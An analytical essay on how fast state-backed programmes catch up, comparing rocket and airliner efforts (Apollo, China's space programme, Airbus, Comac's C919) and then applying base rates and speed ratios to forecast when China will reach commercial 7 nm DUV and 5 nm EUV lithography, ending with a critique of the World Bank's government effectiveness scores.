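Unlike weapons laboratories, chipmakers must sell what they make, but the two fields differ in so many other ways that it is hard to say how much this matters. Aerospace allows a closer comparison. In missiles and space, a state needs only a few working units and can pay almost any price for them, so its goal is a demonstration. Airliners and their engines have a market goal, because they must pass certification, fly several times a day for decades and win over airlines that could buy from Boeing instead. If followers lag because they must win over buyers, states should catch up faster with rockets than with airliners.

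### Missiles, satellites and people in orbit

The table gives the first success in each country, with the lag behind the front-runner in brackets.

| Milestone | Soviet Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missile, long-range flight | August 1957 | November 1958 (15 months) | May 1980 (almost 23 years) |
| Satellite | October 1957 | January 1958 (4 months) | April 1970 (12.5 years) |
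| Person in orbit | April 1961 | February 1962 (10 months) | October 2003 (42.5 years) |
| People on the Moon | Abandoned | July 1969 | Planned by 2030 (about 61 years) |

The United States was never more than 15 months behind the Soviet Union because it was already building the same things. It had announced a satellite project in 1955. After Sputnik went up, the government also approved an attempt by an army team. The original project's rocket exploded on the launch pad, but the army team reached orbit within three months of approval.

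China's lags were much longer, and as with nuclear weapons, late decisions explain a large part of them. Its crewed space programme began in 1992 and put a person in orbit 11 years later, so about 31 years of the 42-year lag had passed before the programme started. An earlier crewed project had ended in 1972 without a flight. The American Mercury programme took a little over three years to put a person in orbit, which gives China a speed ratio of 0.3, even though China bought Russian technology and training.

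The Chinese satellite also took two attempts. Mao's government ordered one in 1958, hoping to launch it by 1960, but shelved the project as the economy collapsed. A second project started in 1965 and reached orbit in 1970, on schedule. Also in 1965, planners set out to develop four types of missile by 1972. The largest, the DF-5, made a partly successful test flight in 1971, but China did not fly it to full range until 1980.

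China next aims to land astronauts on the Moon. *China Plans “Two Launches, Lunar Orbit Rendezvous” to Land Taikonauts on Moon* (Smith, 2026) reports that China plans to test the spacecraft in 2027 and the lander in 2028, then fly a full rehearsal in 2029, all without a crew. China's space agency said in late November that its new Moon rocket would make a test flight after joint exercises at the launch site, according to Xinhua's *China steadily advances lunar exploration endeavors* (2026). NASA hopes to land first, in 2028.

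### What money and a fixed goal bought

In May 1961 President Kennedy set the goal of landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. NASA achieved the landing eight years and two months later. It had been studying a landing since 1959, so it could answer Kennedy's questions quickly.

Apollo cost $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*. In 1966, the peak year, it took 2.2% of federal spending and 0.4% of GDP, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. Today, 0.4% of US GDP would be roughly $120 billion a year. NASA as a whole took about 4.4% of the federal budget in 1966, according to CBS News' *Apollo 11*.

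Apollo's annual funding rose tenfold in its first few years, and NASA's own staff grew from about 10,000 in 1960 to nearly 35,000 in 1964, according to Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*. Artemis, the current American Moon programme, has had about $6 billion a year since 2017, and its funding stayed flat for most of that time regardless of engineering problems. NASA also lost about a fifth of its employees in 2025. The Planetary Society, where Dreier works, campaigns for spending on space, so it has a reason to blame low budgets for delays. Dreier does acknowledge that Artemis can use launch sites and a commercial space industry that Apollo lacked.

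Money alone does not explain Apollo's speed. American research on energy technology cost $118 billion between 1974 and 2008, compared with $98 billion for Apollo, both in 2008 dollars. From 1975 to 1980, energy research received $7 billion a year, the same as Apollo's average. The Congressional Research Service calls the energy research less successful and notes that it had several, sometimes conflicting goals and that its technology had to appeal to private companies rather than the government. Because both differences were present at once, the comparison cannot show which mattered more.

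The Soviet Union also had a fixed goal, but it never landed people on the Moon, despite being first with an intercontinental missile, a satellite and a person in orbit. In 1964 its leaders ordered a landing by 1967–68. Rival design bureaus competed for the work and the money, and the giant N1 rocket failed on all four launches. The government cancelled the rocket in 1974.

### Airbus took three decades

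According to the magazine Works in Progress, the French, British and German governments agreed in 1967 to pay the whole development cost of a wide-body airliner, the A300. They set up the Airbus consortium in 1970. Airbus delivered its first A300 in 1974, but it delivered only 57 in the first five years. Large sales did not begin until 1979. Airbus first delivered more airliners than Boeing in 2003, 33 years after its founding.

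Europe had the engineering skill to build jet airliners, and Britain had put the first one, the Comet, into service in 1952. But by 1984, American companies had delivered 84% of the world's large passenger jets, according to figures in *Industrial Policy and International Competition in Wide-Bodied Jet Aircraft* (Baldwin and Krugman, 1988). Boeing had delivered 1,834 of its 727s, while the best-selling European jet had 279 deliveries. Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France paid for, had 14. Germany's VFW 614, a short-haul jet, had ten when its state aid ended in 1977.

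Works in Progress attributes Airbus's success mainly to its attention to customers. The economist Paul Seabright agrees that engineers shaped Concorde more than customers did, but in *National and European Champions* (Seabright, 2005) he also argues that aerospace suits patient governments unusually well. Development costs are huge, the cost of each plane falls as output grows, and airlines mostly want the same thing, which is to carry a given number of people a given distance safely on little fuel. Persistence therefore matters more than flexibility. Seabright found no evidence that politicians choose projects worse than private investors do, only that they are much worse at ending failing ones, a reluctance that may have helped Airbus.

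### Did the public support pay?

Baldwin and Krugman modelled the competition between the A300 and Boeing's 767 and compared it with a world without Airbus. In their central case, the A300 needed a subsidy of about $1.5 billion in 1974 dollars. Boeing had circulated figures of $10–12 billion. Competition lowered prices for European airlines and their passengers, but they gained slightly less than the subsidy cost, so Europe lost $37 million overall. The United States lost about $3 billion, because Boeing's lost profits outweighed the gains to American customers.

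The result for Europe depends heavily on the assumptions. The central case discounts future gains and costs by 5% a year. At 3%, Europe gains almost $600 million, and at 10% it loses almost $900 million. If airlines are less sensitive to price, the subsidy falls to about $300 million and European customers gain close to $2 billion. Baldwin and Krugman chose the model's cost figures so that the A300 could not make a commercial profit, as most studies of the time predicted. Their finding that Airbus needed a subsidy therefore results partly from this assumption. The model predicted sales of 398 A300s by 1998, and Airbus eventually built 561.

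Seabright and Damien Neven estimated in 1995 that governments would make a comfortable return on their investment in Airbus. They expected most of it to come out of Boeing's profits, with only modest gains for airlines and passengers. Each manufacturer would build fewer planes at higher cost, and the American company McDonnell Douglas would weaken or leave the industry. Ten years later, Seabright wrote that events seemed to have confirmed the estimate, but that there were no reliable accounts with which to test it rigorously.

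The two studies agree that Boeing lost heavily and that European taxpayers did not lose anything close to what Boeing claimed. The dispute continued at the World Trade Organization (WTO). Aerospace Manufacturing and Design presents Boeing's side of the case, which is that Airbus received over $20 billion in illegal subsidies, including $15 billion in launch aid. Launch aid is a government loan that the manufacturer repays from sales, so the full value of the loans would overstate their cost to taxpayers. The WTO also found that Boeing had received illegal subsidies.

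### Brazil, Indonesia and Japan

Brazil's government founded Embraer in 1969. Its first aircraft was the Bandeirante, a small turboprop, of which it sold about 500. After Embraer made heavy losses, the government privatised it in 1994. Its first regional jet, the ERJ 145, reached airlines two years later, and by about 2000 Embraer and the Canadian company Bombardier dominated the market for small jets. Embraer bought its engines and electronics abroad and stayed out of Boeing's and Airbus's main markets. The state kept supporting the company after the sale with export credits that the WTO ruled illegal.

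Indonesia founded its aircraft company, later called IPTN, in 1976 under B. J. Habibie, an engineer who had worked in the German aircraft industry and was close to President Suharto. IPTN assembled Spanish transport planes under licence, then designed one jointly with the Spanish company CASA, and finally designed its own 50-seat airliner, the N-250, which first flew in August 1995. In January 1998, during the Asian financial crisis, the International Monetary Fund required Indonesia to end state support for IPTN as a condition of its rescue loans. The N-250 never entered service. IPTN had progressed from licensed assembly to designing its own airliner in about 20 years, but its dependence on state funding left it vulnerable to the crisis.

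Japan had far more money and better engineers, and its companies already made large parts of Boeing's aircraft. Japan's previous airliner, the YS-11, had sold 182 and lost money. In 2008 Mitsubishi launched a regional jet, later named the SpaceJet, with support from the economy ministry. The company promised the first delivery in 2013, first flew the aircraft in 2015 and then had to redesign its wiring and electronics bay to meet safety rules. Making excellent parts had not taught Mitsubishi how to get a complete aircraft certified, and it cancelled the programme in 2023 without delivering a plane.

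### China's C919

China launched the C919 programme, a rival to the Airbus A320 and Boeing 737, in 2008. Its manufacturer, the state-owned Comac, expected a first flight in 2014 and deliveries from 2016, according to WNYC's *Chinese-Made Passenger Jet Takes Off For Its First Test Flight*. The first flight came in May 2017, the first delivery in December 2022 and the first commercial flight in May 2023, 35 years after the A320 entered service. The announced budget was 58 billion yuan, and outside estimates of the actual cost exceed 125 billion.

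According to Fortune (2016), a larger risk than delays was that the C919 would be "dead on arrival", since Comac had not designed it to be lighter than comparable Boeings and Airbuses. The aircraft has still sold mostly to buyers that the Chinese government controls. By the end of September 2026, Comac had delivered 43, of which 42 went to China's three big state-owned airlines, according to Global Times' *C919’s average daily flights per aircraft approaching Airbus A320’s level* (2026). Each C919 averaged 3.2 flights a day in the first nine months of 2026, against 3.7 for an A320, and in August Air China opened the C919's first international route, to Ulaanbaatar.

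C919 production has fallen far short of plans. Comac once aimed to build 150 a year by 2020. Chen's *C919 Deliveries Fall Short Despite Reported Cuts To Production Target* reports that Comac cut its 2025 target from 75 to 25. It delivered 15. The three airlines expected 33 in 2026, according to Chen's *China’s Airlines Expect 33 Comac C919 Deliveries In 2026*, but received 11 in the first nine months. CAPA's December report, *What’s behind COMAC’s slowing pace of deliveries in 2026?*, found that deliveries of all Comac aircraft had fallen 35%, and attributes the fall to trade tensions restricting Comac's access to Western engines and electronics.

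The C919's LEAP engine comes from CFM, a joint venture of GE and the French company Safran. AirInsight reports that the American government suspended export licences for the engine in May 2025 and lifted the suspension in July. Some finished C919s were reportedly waiting for engines in early 2026, according to South China Morning Post's *China's C919 sees delivery delays in 2026* (2026).

The CJ-1000A, a Chinese replacement engine, first ran in 2018, when one estimate put it at least 15 years from service. A later ch-aviation report described it as close to final certification, so that estimate may prove too pessimistic. In 2022 an American court sentenced a Chinese intelligence officer to 20 years in prison for plotting to steal aviation secrets, including GE's engine technology, but theft does not seem to have made the CJ-1000A quick to build.

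### Slippage

Slippage is the time a programme took divided by the time planned, so a value of 2 means it took twice as long as planned. The figures use whole calendar years, except for Apollo.

| Programme | Start | Planned | Actual | Slippage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, Moon landing | 1961 | End of 1969 | July 1969 | 0.95 |
| China, satellite | 1965 | 1970 | 1970 | 1.0 |
| China, person in orbit | 1992 | 2002 | 2003 | 1.1 |
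| China, DF-5 missile | 1965 | 1972 | 1980 | 2.1 |
| Artemis, Moon landing | 2017 | 2024 | 2028 at the earliest | At least 1.6 |
| Soviet Moon landing | 1964 | 1968 | Cancelled 1974 | Never finished |
| Airbus A380, first delivery | 2000 | 2006 | 2007 | 1.2 |
| Boeing 787, first delivery | 2004 | 2008 | 2011 | 1.8 |
| China's C919, first flight | 2008 | 2014 | 2017 | 1.5 |
| China's C919, first delivery | 2008 | 2016 | 2022 | 1.8 |
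| China's C909 regional jet, in service | 2002 | About 2007 | 2016 | 2.8 |
| Mitsubishi SpaceJet, first delivery | 2008 | 2013 | Cancelled 2023 | Never finished |

The four completed rocket programmes have a median slippage of about 1.05, compared with 1.8 for the four completed airliners. This fits the expected pattern, but the gap depends heavily on the start date used for China's satellite. Counting from the first attempt in 1958 gives that programme a slippage of 6 and raises the rocket median to 1.6.

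Slippage also depends as much on the target date as on the programme's performance. The C919 and the Boeing 787 have the same slippage figure, although Boeing was the front-runner and a private company. Artemis looks late because in 2019 the White House brought its Moon landing date forward from 2028 to 2024. If NASA lands in 2028, it will have met the older target.

### Cases that break the pattern

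The pattern can be tested on nine state-backed airliner efforts: Concorde, the VFW 614, Japan's YS-11, Airbus, Embraer, IPTN, the SpaceJet, Comac and Russia's MC-21, which flew in 2017 and should reach airlines in 2027. Seven of them (78%) put at least one aircraft into service, but only Airbus and Embraer (22%) won a lasting share of the world market. Among the rocket programmes that were trying to catch up, six succeeded, while China's first satellite project, its first crewed project and the Soviet Moon landing failed. Followers therefore got an airliner into service about as often as they got a rocket to work, but most of the airliner programmes then failed to sell enough aircraft or are still trying to. The cases are few and hand-picked, and leaving out other unsuccessful European jets makes the airliner record look better than it is.

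Brazil reversed the pattern. While Embraer was selling aircraft around the world, the government's satellite launcher failed in 1997 and 1999 and exploded on the ground in 2003, killing 21 people. Brazil cancelled it in 2016 before it had reached orbit. The launcher programme had little money, and other countries restricted exports of rocket technology, whereas Embraer could buy American engines freely. Access to foreign suppliers may have mattered more in Brazil than the type of goal.

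China's fighter engines are another exception. The air force is a guaranteed customer and can pay whatever an engine costs. Yet the WS-10, begun in the late 1980s, won design approval only in 2005, and China kept buying Russian engines for its fighters for at least another decade. Unlike a rocket engine, which has to work for a few minutes, a fighter engine has to run for hundreds of hours between overhauls, and hundreds of them have to be built to that standard. Forecasters should therefore ask how many reliable copies a goal requires, even when the state is the only buyer.

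## How does a base rate become a date? Chinese lithography as an example

Making advanced chips in volume takes dozens of lithography machines running day and night. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of EUV machines and has about 99% of the market for immersion DUV machines, which put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns. Export controls have kept ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019. Chinese chipmakers can still make 7 nm chips on older ASML machines by printing one layer in several exposures (multipatterning). To expand much beyond their present output, or to go well below 7 nm, they need machines whose sale the Dutch and American governments can block.

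*A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, a June 2026 paper by the AI Futures Project and the publication The Substrate, estimates when China will reach two milestones. The first is large-scale commercial production of 7 nm chips on Chinese immersion DUV machines, and the second is the same for 5 nm chips on Chinese EUV machines. A single working machine would not meet either milestone.

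### Two ways of adding ASML's years

The industry-level method takes the time the world's chip industry needed to go from starting work on a technology to using it commercially, and adds that time to the year China started. Commercial work on EUV began in 1997, when the research consortium EUV LLC formed. TSMC first used ASML's EUV machines for commercial 5 nm production in 2020, 23 years later. Adding 23 years to 2015, when China made EUV a national goal in its Made in China 2025 plan, gives 2038. If the start year is instead around 2021, when Huawei and several new equipment companies began serious commercial work, the method gives 2044.

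The product-level method matches China's best current machine to an older ASML machine, then adds the time ASML needed to advance from there. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a Chinese government project with extensive help from Huawei had built an EUV prototype, which had produced some EUV light but no working chips. The AI Futures Project compares it to the demonstration machines that ASML shipped from 2006 to 2008. ASML's customers reached commercial 5 nm production 12 to 14 years after those shipments, so the method gives 2037 to 2039.

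For DUV, the industry-level calculations use Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), which the state has backed as its main lithography company since 2002. In about 2011, SMEE sold its first KrF machine, an early type of DUV machine that uses a krypton fluoride laser. The product-level calculations use a 28 nm prototype from Yuliangsheng, a younger company with links to Huawei. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing the prototype.

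| Milestone and method | China's starting point | Gap to add | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm DUV, industry | SMEE begins, 2002 | 30 years (1988–2018) | 2032 |
| 7 nm DUV, industry | SMEE's first KrF machine, 2011 | 27 years (1991–2018) | 2038 |
| 7 nm DUV, product | Yuliangsheng prototype, 2025 | 8 years (2007–2015) | 2033 |
| 7 nm DUV, product | Yuliangsheng prototype, 2025 | 11 years (2007–2018) | 2036 |
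| 5 nm EUV, industry | National goal, 2015 | 23 years (1997–2020) | 2038 |
| 5 nm EUV, industry | Serious commercial work, 2021 | 23 years (1997–2020) | 2044 |
| 5 nm EUV, product | Government prototype, 2025 | 12 years (2008–2020) | 2037 |
| 5 nm EUV, product | Government prototype, 2025 | 14 years (2006–2020) | 2039 |

The two DUV product rows differ because ASML shipped a machine capable of 7 nm production in 2015, but TSMC did not make 7 nm chips commercially until 2018. The AI Futures Project treats the midpoint of each range as its median. For DUV, the median is about 2035 by either method. For EUV, it is 2041 by the industry-level method and 2038 by the product-level method.

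The industry-level dates depend on choosing equivalent starting points for both sides, which is hard. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, dates fundamental EUV research from 1981 and applied research from 1993. Counting from those years makes the gap 39 or 27 years instead of 23. A paragraph in a government plan is also a weaker start than a consortium of companies. The DUV calculation has a similar problem, because the 30-year gap begins with a working Nikon machine in 1988, while SMEE had no machine in 2002. At the industry's pace, 2032 is probably too early.

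All of these calculations rely on one company's history. One reader of the AI Futures Project forecast objected that the upper bound should be "never", because nothing guarantees that China will succeed. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance that China never succeeds at one in three, and otherwise spreads the odds evenly over 2038–2044. The overall chance of success then reaches 50% three-quarters of the way through that range, so the median moves from 2041 to the middle of 2042. If the chance of "never" is above 50%, there is no median date. Five of the nine state-led chip programmes counted earlier never reached the frontier, so a forecaster who applied that rate to China would have no median date.

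### China's pace against ASML's

Both methods add ASML's years unchanged, so they assume that China moves at exactly ASML's pace. A forecaster who disagrees can divide the gap by a speed ratio, s:

date = start + gap ÷ s

With the 2025 prototype and the 12-year gap, a ratio of 1 gives 2037, 1.5 gives 2033 and 2 gives 2031. The table rounds to the nearest year.

| Speed ratio | EUV, 12-year gap | EUV, 14-year gap | DUV, 8-year gap | DUV, 11-year gap |
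|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2049 | 2053 | 2041 | 2047 |
| 0.75 | 2041 | 2044 | 2036 | 2040 |
| 1 | 2037 | 2039 | 2033 | 2036 |
| 1.5 | 2033 | 2034 | 2030 | 2032 |
| 2 | 2031 | 2032 | 2029 | 2031 |

Slowness moves the date much further than speed does. Halving ASML's pace adds 12 years to the first column, while doubling it saves six.

Earlier programmes give some idea of which ratios are realistic. The Soviet bomb project managed 0.75, and SMIC has managed 0.5 at best between 7 nm and 5 nm. Japanese memory makers managed about 1.8, going from the 1K chip to the 64K chip in about five years when American companies had taken nine. But they could buy foreign equipment and license foreign designs, which the controls on lithography are meant to prevent.

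The forecast's own dates also imply a ratio for China so far. If SMEE in 2002 was where the industry stood in 1988, and Yuliangsheng in 2025 was where ASML stood in 2007, China took 23 years to make progress that took the front-runners 19, a ratio of about 0.8. Counting from SMEE's first KrF machine instead gives 1.1. For EUV, counting from 2015, China covered 9 to 11 years of ASML's path in 10, a ratio close to 1.

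If the count starts in 2021 instead, China would have covered those nine to 11 years in four, a ratio above 2, and at that pace it would reach commercial 5 nm production between 2029 and 2031. Yet the forecast's latest date, 2044, comes from the 2021 start. A forecaster who believes in the late start should therefore either expect a date earlier than 2044 or doubt that the prototype matches an ASML machine from 2006. The doubt seems reasonable, because the project reportedly built the prototype partly from salvaged ASML components.

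The longer-range scenario by a member of the *AI 2027* team assumed twice ASML's pace, which its writer later considered optimistic. It has China mass-producing 7 nm-capable DUV machines by 2027 and on course for EUV in 2031, the same EUV date the formula gives for a ratio of 2. The DUV date is six years before the earliest product-level date of 2033. About four of those years come from the assumed pace, and the other two mostly from the starting point, a 28 nm machine that SMEE was supposed to have finished in 2023. The AI Futures Project thinks the evidence for that machine is mostly statements and industry rumours. An SMEE shareholder announced it online in December 2023, but the post quickly disappeared.

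He defended the pace by comparing resources with ASML's. He estimated that ASML spent about $30 billion on research and development between 2000 and 2024 and used about 300,000 person-years, or about $1.2 billion and 12,000 people a year. In his story, two Chinese efforts each spend more than $10 billion a year and employ about 10,000 people. Together they have 17 times ASML's average budget but less than twice its staff. Another reader of the AI Futures Project forecast suggested that pace should rise with the square root of the number of engineers. By that rule, the staff in the story would work at about 1.3 times ASML's pace, and the EUV date would be 2034 instead of 2031.

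### Reasons to move the date

China can avoid ASML's mistakes. ASML tried liquid xenon as the fuel for its EUV light source before it settled on droplets of tin, and Chinese engineers can go straight to tin. They can also learn from former ASML employees. Sources in the government's EUV project said the prototype would have been "nearly impossible" without their expertise. In a 2021 survey by CSET, seven industry experts rated skilled people as China's main bottleneck in chipmaking equipment, about as important as money, blueprints and machines to inspect combined.

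Espionage and second-hand parts help too. Chinese hackers have broken into ASML several times, and about 100 recent graduates in the EUV project take apart and reassemble components. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told ASML it suspected that one of the company's EUV machines had reached China (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026, *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*). Chinese engineers would learn a great deal from a complete machine, but they would still lack the suppliers who make its parts.

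The state is also paying for this work through the Big Fund, whose third phase explicitly targets lithography. ASML's suppliers needed a business case before they would invest, whereas Chinese suppliers know that the government wants the machine and will probably buy it. AI tools may also speed up some of the software and simulation work.

However, China's suppliers are weak. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and one missing part can hold up the whole machine. ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers, some of which were already the best in the world before EUV, such as Zeiss in optics and Trumpf in lasers. Many of China's suppliers grew out of university research and have little commercial experience. Chinese companies make less than 1% of the photoresists (light-sensitive chemicals) that the country's main types of DUV machine need, and they have barely begun work on those for EUV.

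The other problem is finding customers. ASML improved its machines by working closely with TSMC, Samsung and Intel, and all three invested in ASML to support EUV development. Chinese chipmakers have preferred ASML's machines whenever they could get them, because a worse machine means fewer working chips. An executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that "no chip manufacturer has ever dared" to switch on a Chinese lithography machine in its factory. Export controls weaken this preference, as they already have for other chipmaking equipment.

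The reasons to expect faster progress mostly apply to the early part of the path, where a follower can copy a design or avoid a dead end. The reasons to expect delay mostly apply to the later part, when engineers have to make the machine reliable. ASML took two to four years to get from its demonstration machines to a full prototype in 2010, but another ten years to reach commercial 5 nm production. If China doubles ASML's pace up to the full prototype and only matches it afterwards, the product-level dates move from 2037 and 2039 to 2036 and 2037. For a date near 2030, Chinese engineers would have to get from the full prototype to commercial production faster than ASML did.

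### Why a prototype is not production

A prototype shows that a machine can print a pattern, but a factory needs the machine to do so thousands of times, quickly and in exactly the right place. Engineers judge it by throughput (wafers per hour), overlay (how precisely each layer lines up with the one below), yield (the share of chips that work) and how long it runs between breakdowns.

Small errors add up because a chip has many layers. In an invented example, a chip has 40 critical layers, and a single bad one ruins it. If the machine prints each layer correctly 99% of the time, about 67% of the chips work. At 95%, only about 13% do. The two machines would be hard to tell apart at a trade fair, but a chipmaker using the second could go bankrupt.

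SMEE shows how long the last step, from prototype to commercial sales, can take. It built a prototype of a 90 nm DUV machine in 2011 and has sold hardly any in the 15 years since. Its earlier KrF machine brought in about $50 million before SMEE dropped it for lack of interest. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* describes lithography as the most stubborn bottleneck in China's chip equipment industry and finds that SMEE's largest market share is in i-line machines, an older type used for older chips. Even ASML's EUV machines could be called pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019.

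### What happened between July and October 2026

About a month after the forecast came out, The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that China had begun making immersion DUV machines in series. It names the manufacturer as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology, a state-owned company that started in 2023 with 7 billion yuan of capital and has taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. The company planned to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. By the end of July it had delivered the first five, and chipmakers were starting to test them in their factories, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026).

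ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) presents the news as an embarrassment for the AI Futures Project. But its headline overstates the project's forecast, which gave 2032 as the earliest DUV date and was about making 7 nm chips at scale, not delivering a handful of 28 nm machines. JP Morgan's analysts made the same distinction when ASML's share price fell 8%.

The news moves the date slightly. The AI Futures Project had expected Yuliangsheng to offer a machine in 2027 that resembled the one ASML launched in 2009. If Aishengna's machine is its equal, it arrived a year early, and the product-level dates become 2032 and 2035 instead of 2033 and 2036. Even a one-year shift may be too much, since a source told Reuters that the machine needs more testing and is still far from matching ASML's competing models. Aishengna would also have built only about 25 machines by the end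 of 2027, while ASML makes about 130 a year, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026), and China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024.

A better sign for China is that the state has put the two rival teams into one company and found three chipmakers to take that company's machines. The AI Futures Project had warned that competing projects could spread resources too thin, and named adoption by chipmakers as the most useful thing to watch. If SMIC is still using Aishengna's machines on its production lines in late 2027 and has ordered more, a ratio above 1 would be easier to defend.

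In October the startup Langdao Silex showed a prototype EUV light source at a Shanghai trade fair. The company says that 90% of the parts are Chinese and that the source produces more than 15 watts. ASML was already using 250-watt sources in 2018, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be* (2026). At 15 watts, each exposure would take about 17 times as long as with a 250-watt source. These are the company's own specifications, and it is unclear whether they describe the model on show, according to EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai*.

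*China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) puts mass production of the source three to five years away, with power and long-term stability as the main problems. That would be 2029 to 2031. ASML shipped its first high-volume EUV machine in 2017, and its customers started 5 nm production three years later. If every other part of a Chinese machine were ready at the same time as the light source, the same lag would mean commercial production could begin between 2032 and 2034, which implies a ratio of 1.3 to 1.7. Assuming the parts will be ready together is optimistic, since the mirrors and photoresists may well take longer.

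Experts disagree about where China stands. An analyst in Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* puts it further back than the AI Futures Project does. ASML's customers needed 16 years from 2004, and adding those 16 years to 2026 gives a product-level date of 2042. Jensen Huang of Nvidia expects China to have its own advanced lithography machines by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang thinks China will develop its own advanced lithography chipmaking tools*. Nvidia wants to sell chips in China, so Huang has an interest in arguing that export controls cannot hold the country back for long.

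### Asking experts or asking a crowd

Dates on forecasting sites have mostly been earlier than the base rates imply. In September 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 90% chance that a Chinese factory would use EUV in volume production before 2033. At ASML's pace the earliest date is 2037, so their forecast implies about a 90% chance of a ratio above 1.5, unless they expected China to obtain foreign machines, which the question's title does not exclude. Metaculus's median date for China manufacturing EUV equipment domestically was June 2027, but the AI Futures Project points out that a single prototype might resolve that question many years before China has machines suitable for a factory.

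RAND defined its questions more precisely. In October 2024 the RAND Forecasting Initiative, its public forecasting site, asked whether a Chinese organisation would, before 2026, produce immersion DUV machines that could process at least 140 wafers an hour. It also asked whether one would, before 2030, produce EUV machines that could process at least 90 an hour, not counting machines for research, prototypes or demonstrations. Forecasters on the site gave the EUV outcome a 45% chance, according to *Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines* (2024).

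That probability is high given ASML's pace. ASML shipped its first high-volume EUV machine nine to 11 years after its demonstration machines. China would have to get there from its 2025 prototype in less than five years, or about 1.8 to 2.2 times as fast. So the participants gave nearly even odds that China would match or beat the pace of Japan's memory makers. They also knew that nobody would score their answers, which may have made them less careful.

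RAND asked the questions partly to compare the crowd with its own analysts. Its *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* (2026) assesses crowd forecasting alongside the Delphi method, in which a small panel of experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise. RAND's listing says the aim was to judge what each method can contribute to the study of technological competition between countries. A 2026 summary of the same title by ThinkTankWeekly, an outside site, reports that both groups named similar factors, and that the Delphi panel was slightly more accurate and put more emphasis on how little time China had.

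The accuracy finding can rest on only one question, because only the DUV deadline had passed when the report came out in May 2026. China missed that deadline because Aishengna's first machines came about half a year late. When a single question resolves "no", the group that gave the lower probability looks more accurate, even if it is too pessimistic in general. The EUV question will not settle the comparison before 2030 unless a Chinese company succeeds sooner.

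## Is competence a trait of the country or of the programme?

The speed ratios for lithography describe particular programmes. For a programme that has just begun, a forecaster has no such ratio and may rely on a general impression of the country, for example that China builds quickly or that Washington is gridlocked. This works only if a government that runs one programme well usually runs the next one well too. Political scientists have spent decades scoring whole states, while sociologists have studied why some agencies perform far better than the rest of the state.

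### Scoring a whole state

The best-known score is the World Bank's Government Effectiveness indicator. *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (Jiang, Jain and colleagues, 2025) defines it as perceptions of the quality of public services, the civil service, and policy-making and implementation, and of the credibility of a government's decisions. It is one of six indicators that the Bank builds from 14 surveys of households and firms and 21 expert assessments. These sources record what people think of a government, which may differ from how often its programmes meet their targets.

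The Bank treats each source as a noisy reading of a hidden quantity, g, the country's true effectiveness:

y = α + β(g + ε)

Here y is the source's rating of the country, α corrects for how generously the source rates, β corrects for how widely its ratings are spread, and ε is its error. The country's score is an average of the corrected ratings that gives more weight to sources with smaller errors.

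The error band comes from the same model. If a country has n sources, each with error variance v, the standard deviation of its score is 1/√(1 + n/v), and the true value has a 90% chance of lying within 1.64 standard deviations of the score. According to the World Bank's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a score from one source has a margin of error about twice as wide as a score from five, and the typical country has about nine sources. If all sources are equally good, the twofold difference implies that v is about one third, so a country with nine sources has a margin of roughly ±0.3.

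Scores run from about −2.5 to 2.5, and the world average is near 0. The table's values, which run up to 2023, come from HistorySaid's *Singapore vs United States* and *Mexico vs China*, unofficial copies of the Bank's data. They predate December 2025, when the Bank revised its method and recalculated the scores for all years, so its current figures may differ a little. Trading Economics gives the same American score for 2023.

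| Country | 2005 | 2013 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 2.00 | 2.13 | 2.14 | 2.32 |
| United States | 1.53 | 1.52 | 1.26 | 1.22 |
| China | −0.14 | −0.01 | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| Mexico | 0.03 | 0.30 | −0.28 | −0.20 |

The gap between the World Bank's scores for the United States and China shrank from 1.67 in 2005 to 0.54 in 2023. With a margin of 0.3 on each score, the two ranges for 2023 (0.9–1.5 and 0.4–1.0) overlap slightly, and the Bank advises readers not to make much of a difference when ranges overlap. That rule is stricter than a direct test, which on the same assumptions would put the United States narrowly ahead. China's score also fell from 0.81 in 2021 to 0.49 in 2022 and then recovered to 0.68. The Chinese state's abilities can hardly have changed that fast, and the Bank considers most year-to-year changes too small to mean anything.

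### What the scores can predict

National scores are useful for outcomes that depend on ordinary work in thousands of clinics and offices across a country. Jiang and colleagues cite research showing that public health spending reduces child mortality only where governance is strong. The American aid agency MCC, which compares poor countries with the median for their income group, links effective bureaucracies to more vaccination, lower child mortality and less corruption.

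A technology programme needs only a few excellent organisations, which a national average can hide. The score also doesn't reflect a country's size. Singapore scores far above both the United States and China, but it has no rocket industry and no company training the most capable AI models. The World Bank's *What are the WGI?* recommends the scores for broad comparisons and warns that they are often too coarse to guide specific reforms. They are even less suited to predicting when a country will build a chipmaking machine.

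A subtler problem is that a country's past results influence its ratings. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that recent events can affect perceptions. An expert who has watched China build high-speed railways for 15 years will probably rate its government more highly, so a forecaster who uses that rating to predict the next Chinese programme is partly counting the railways twice.

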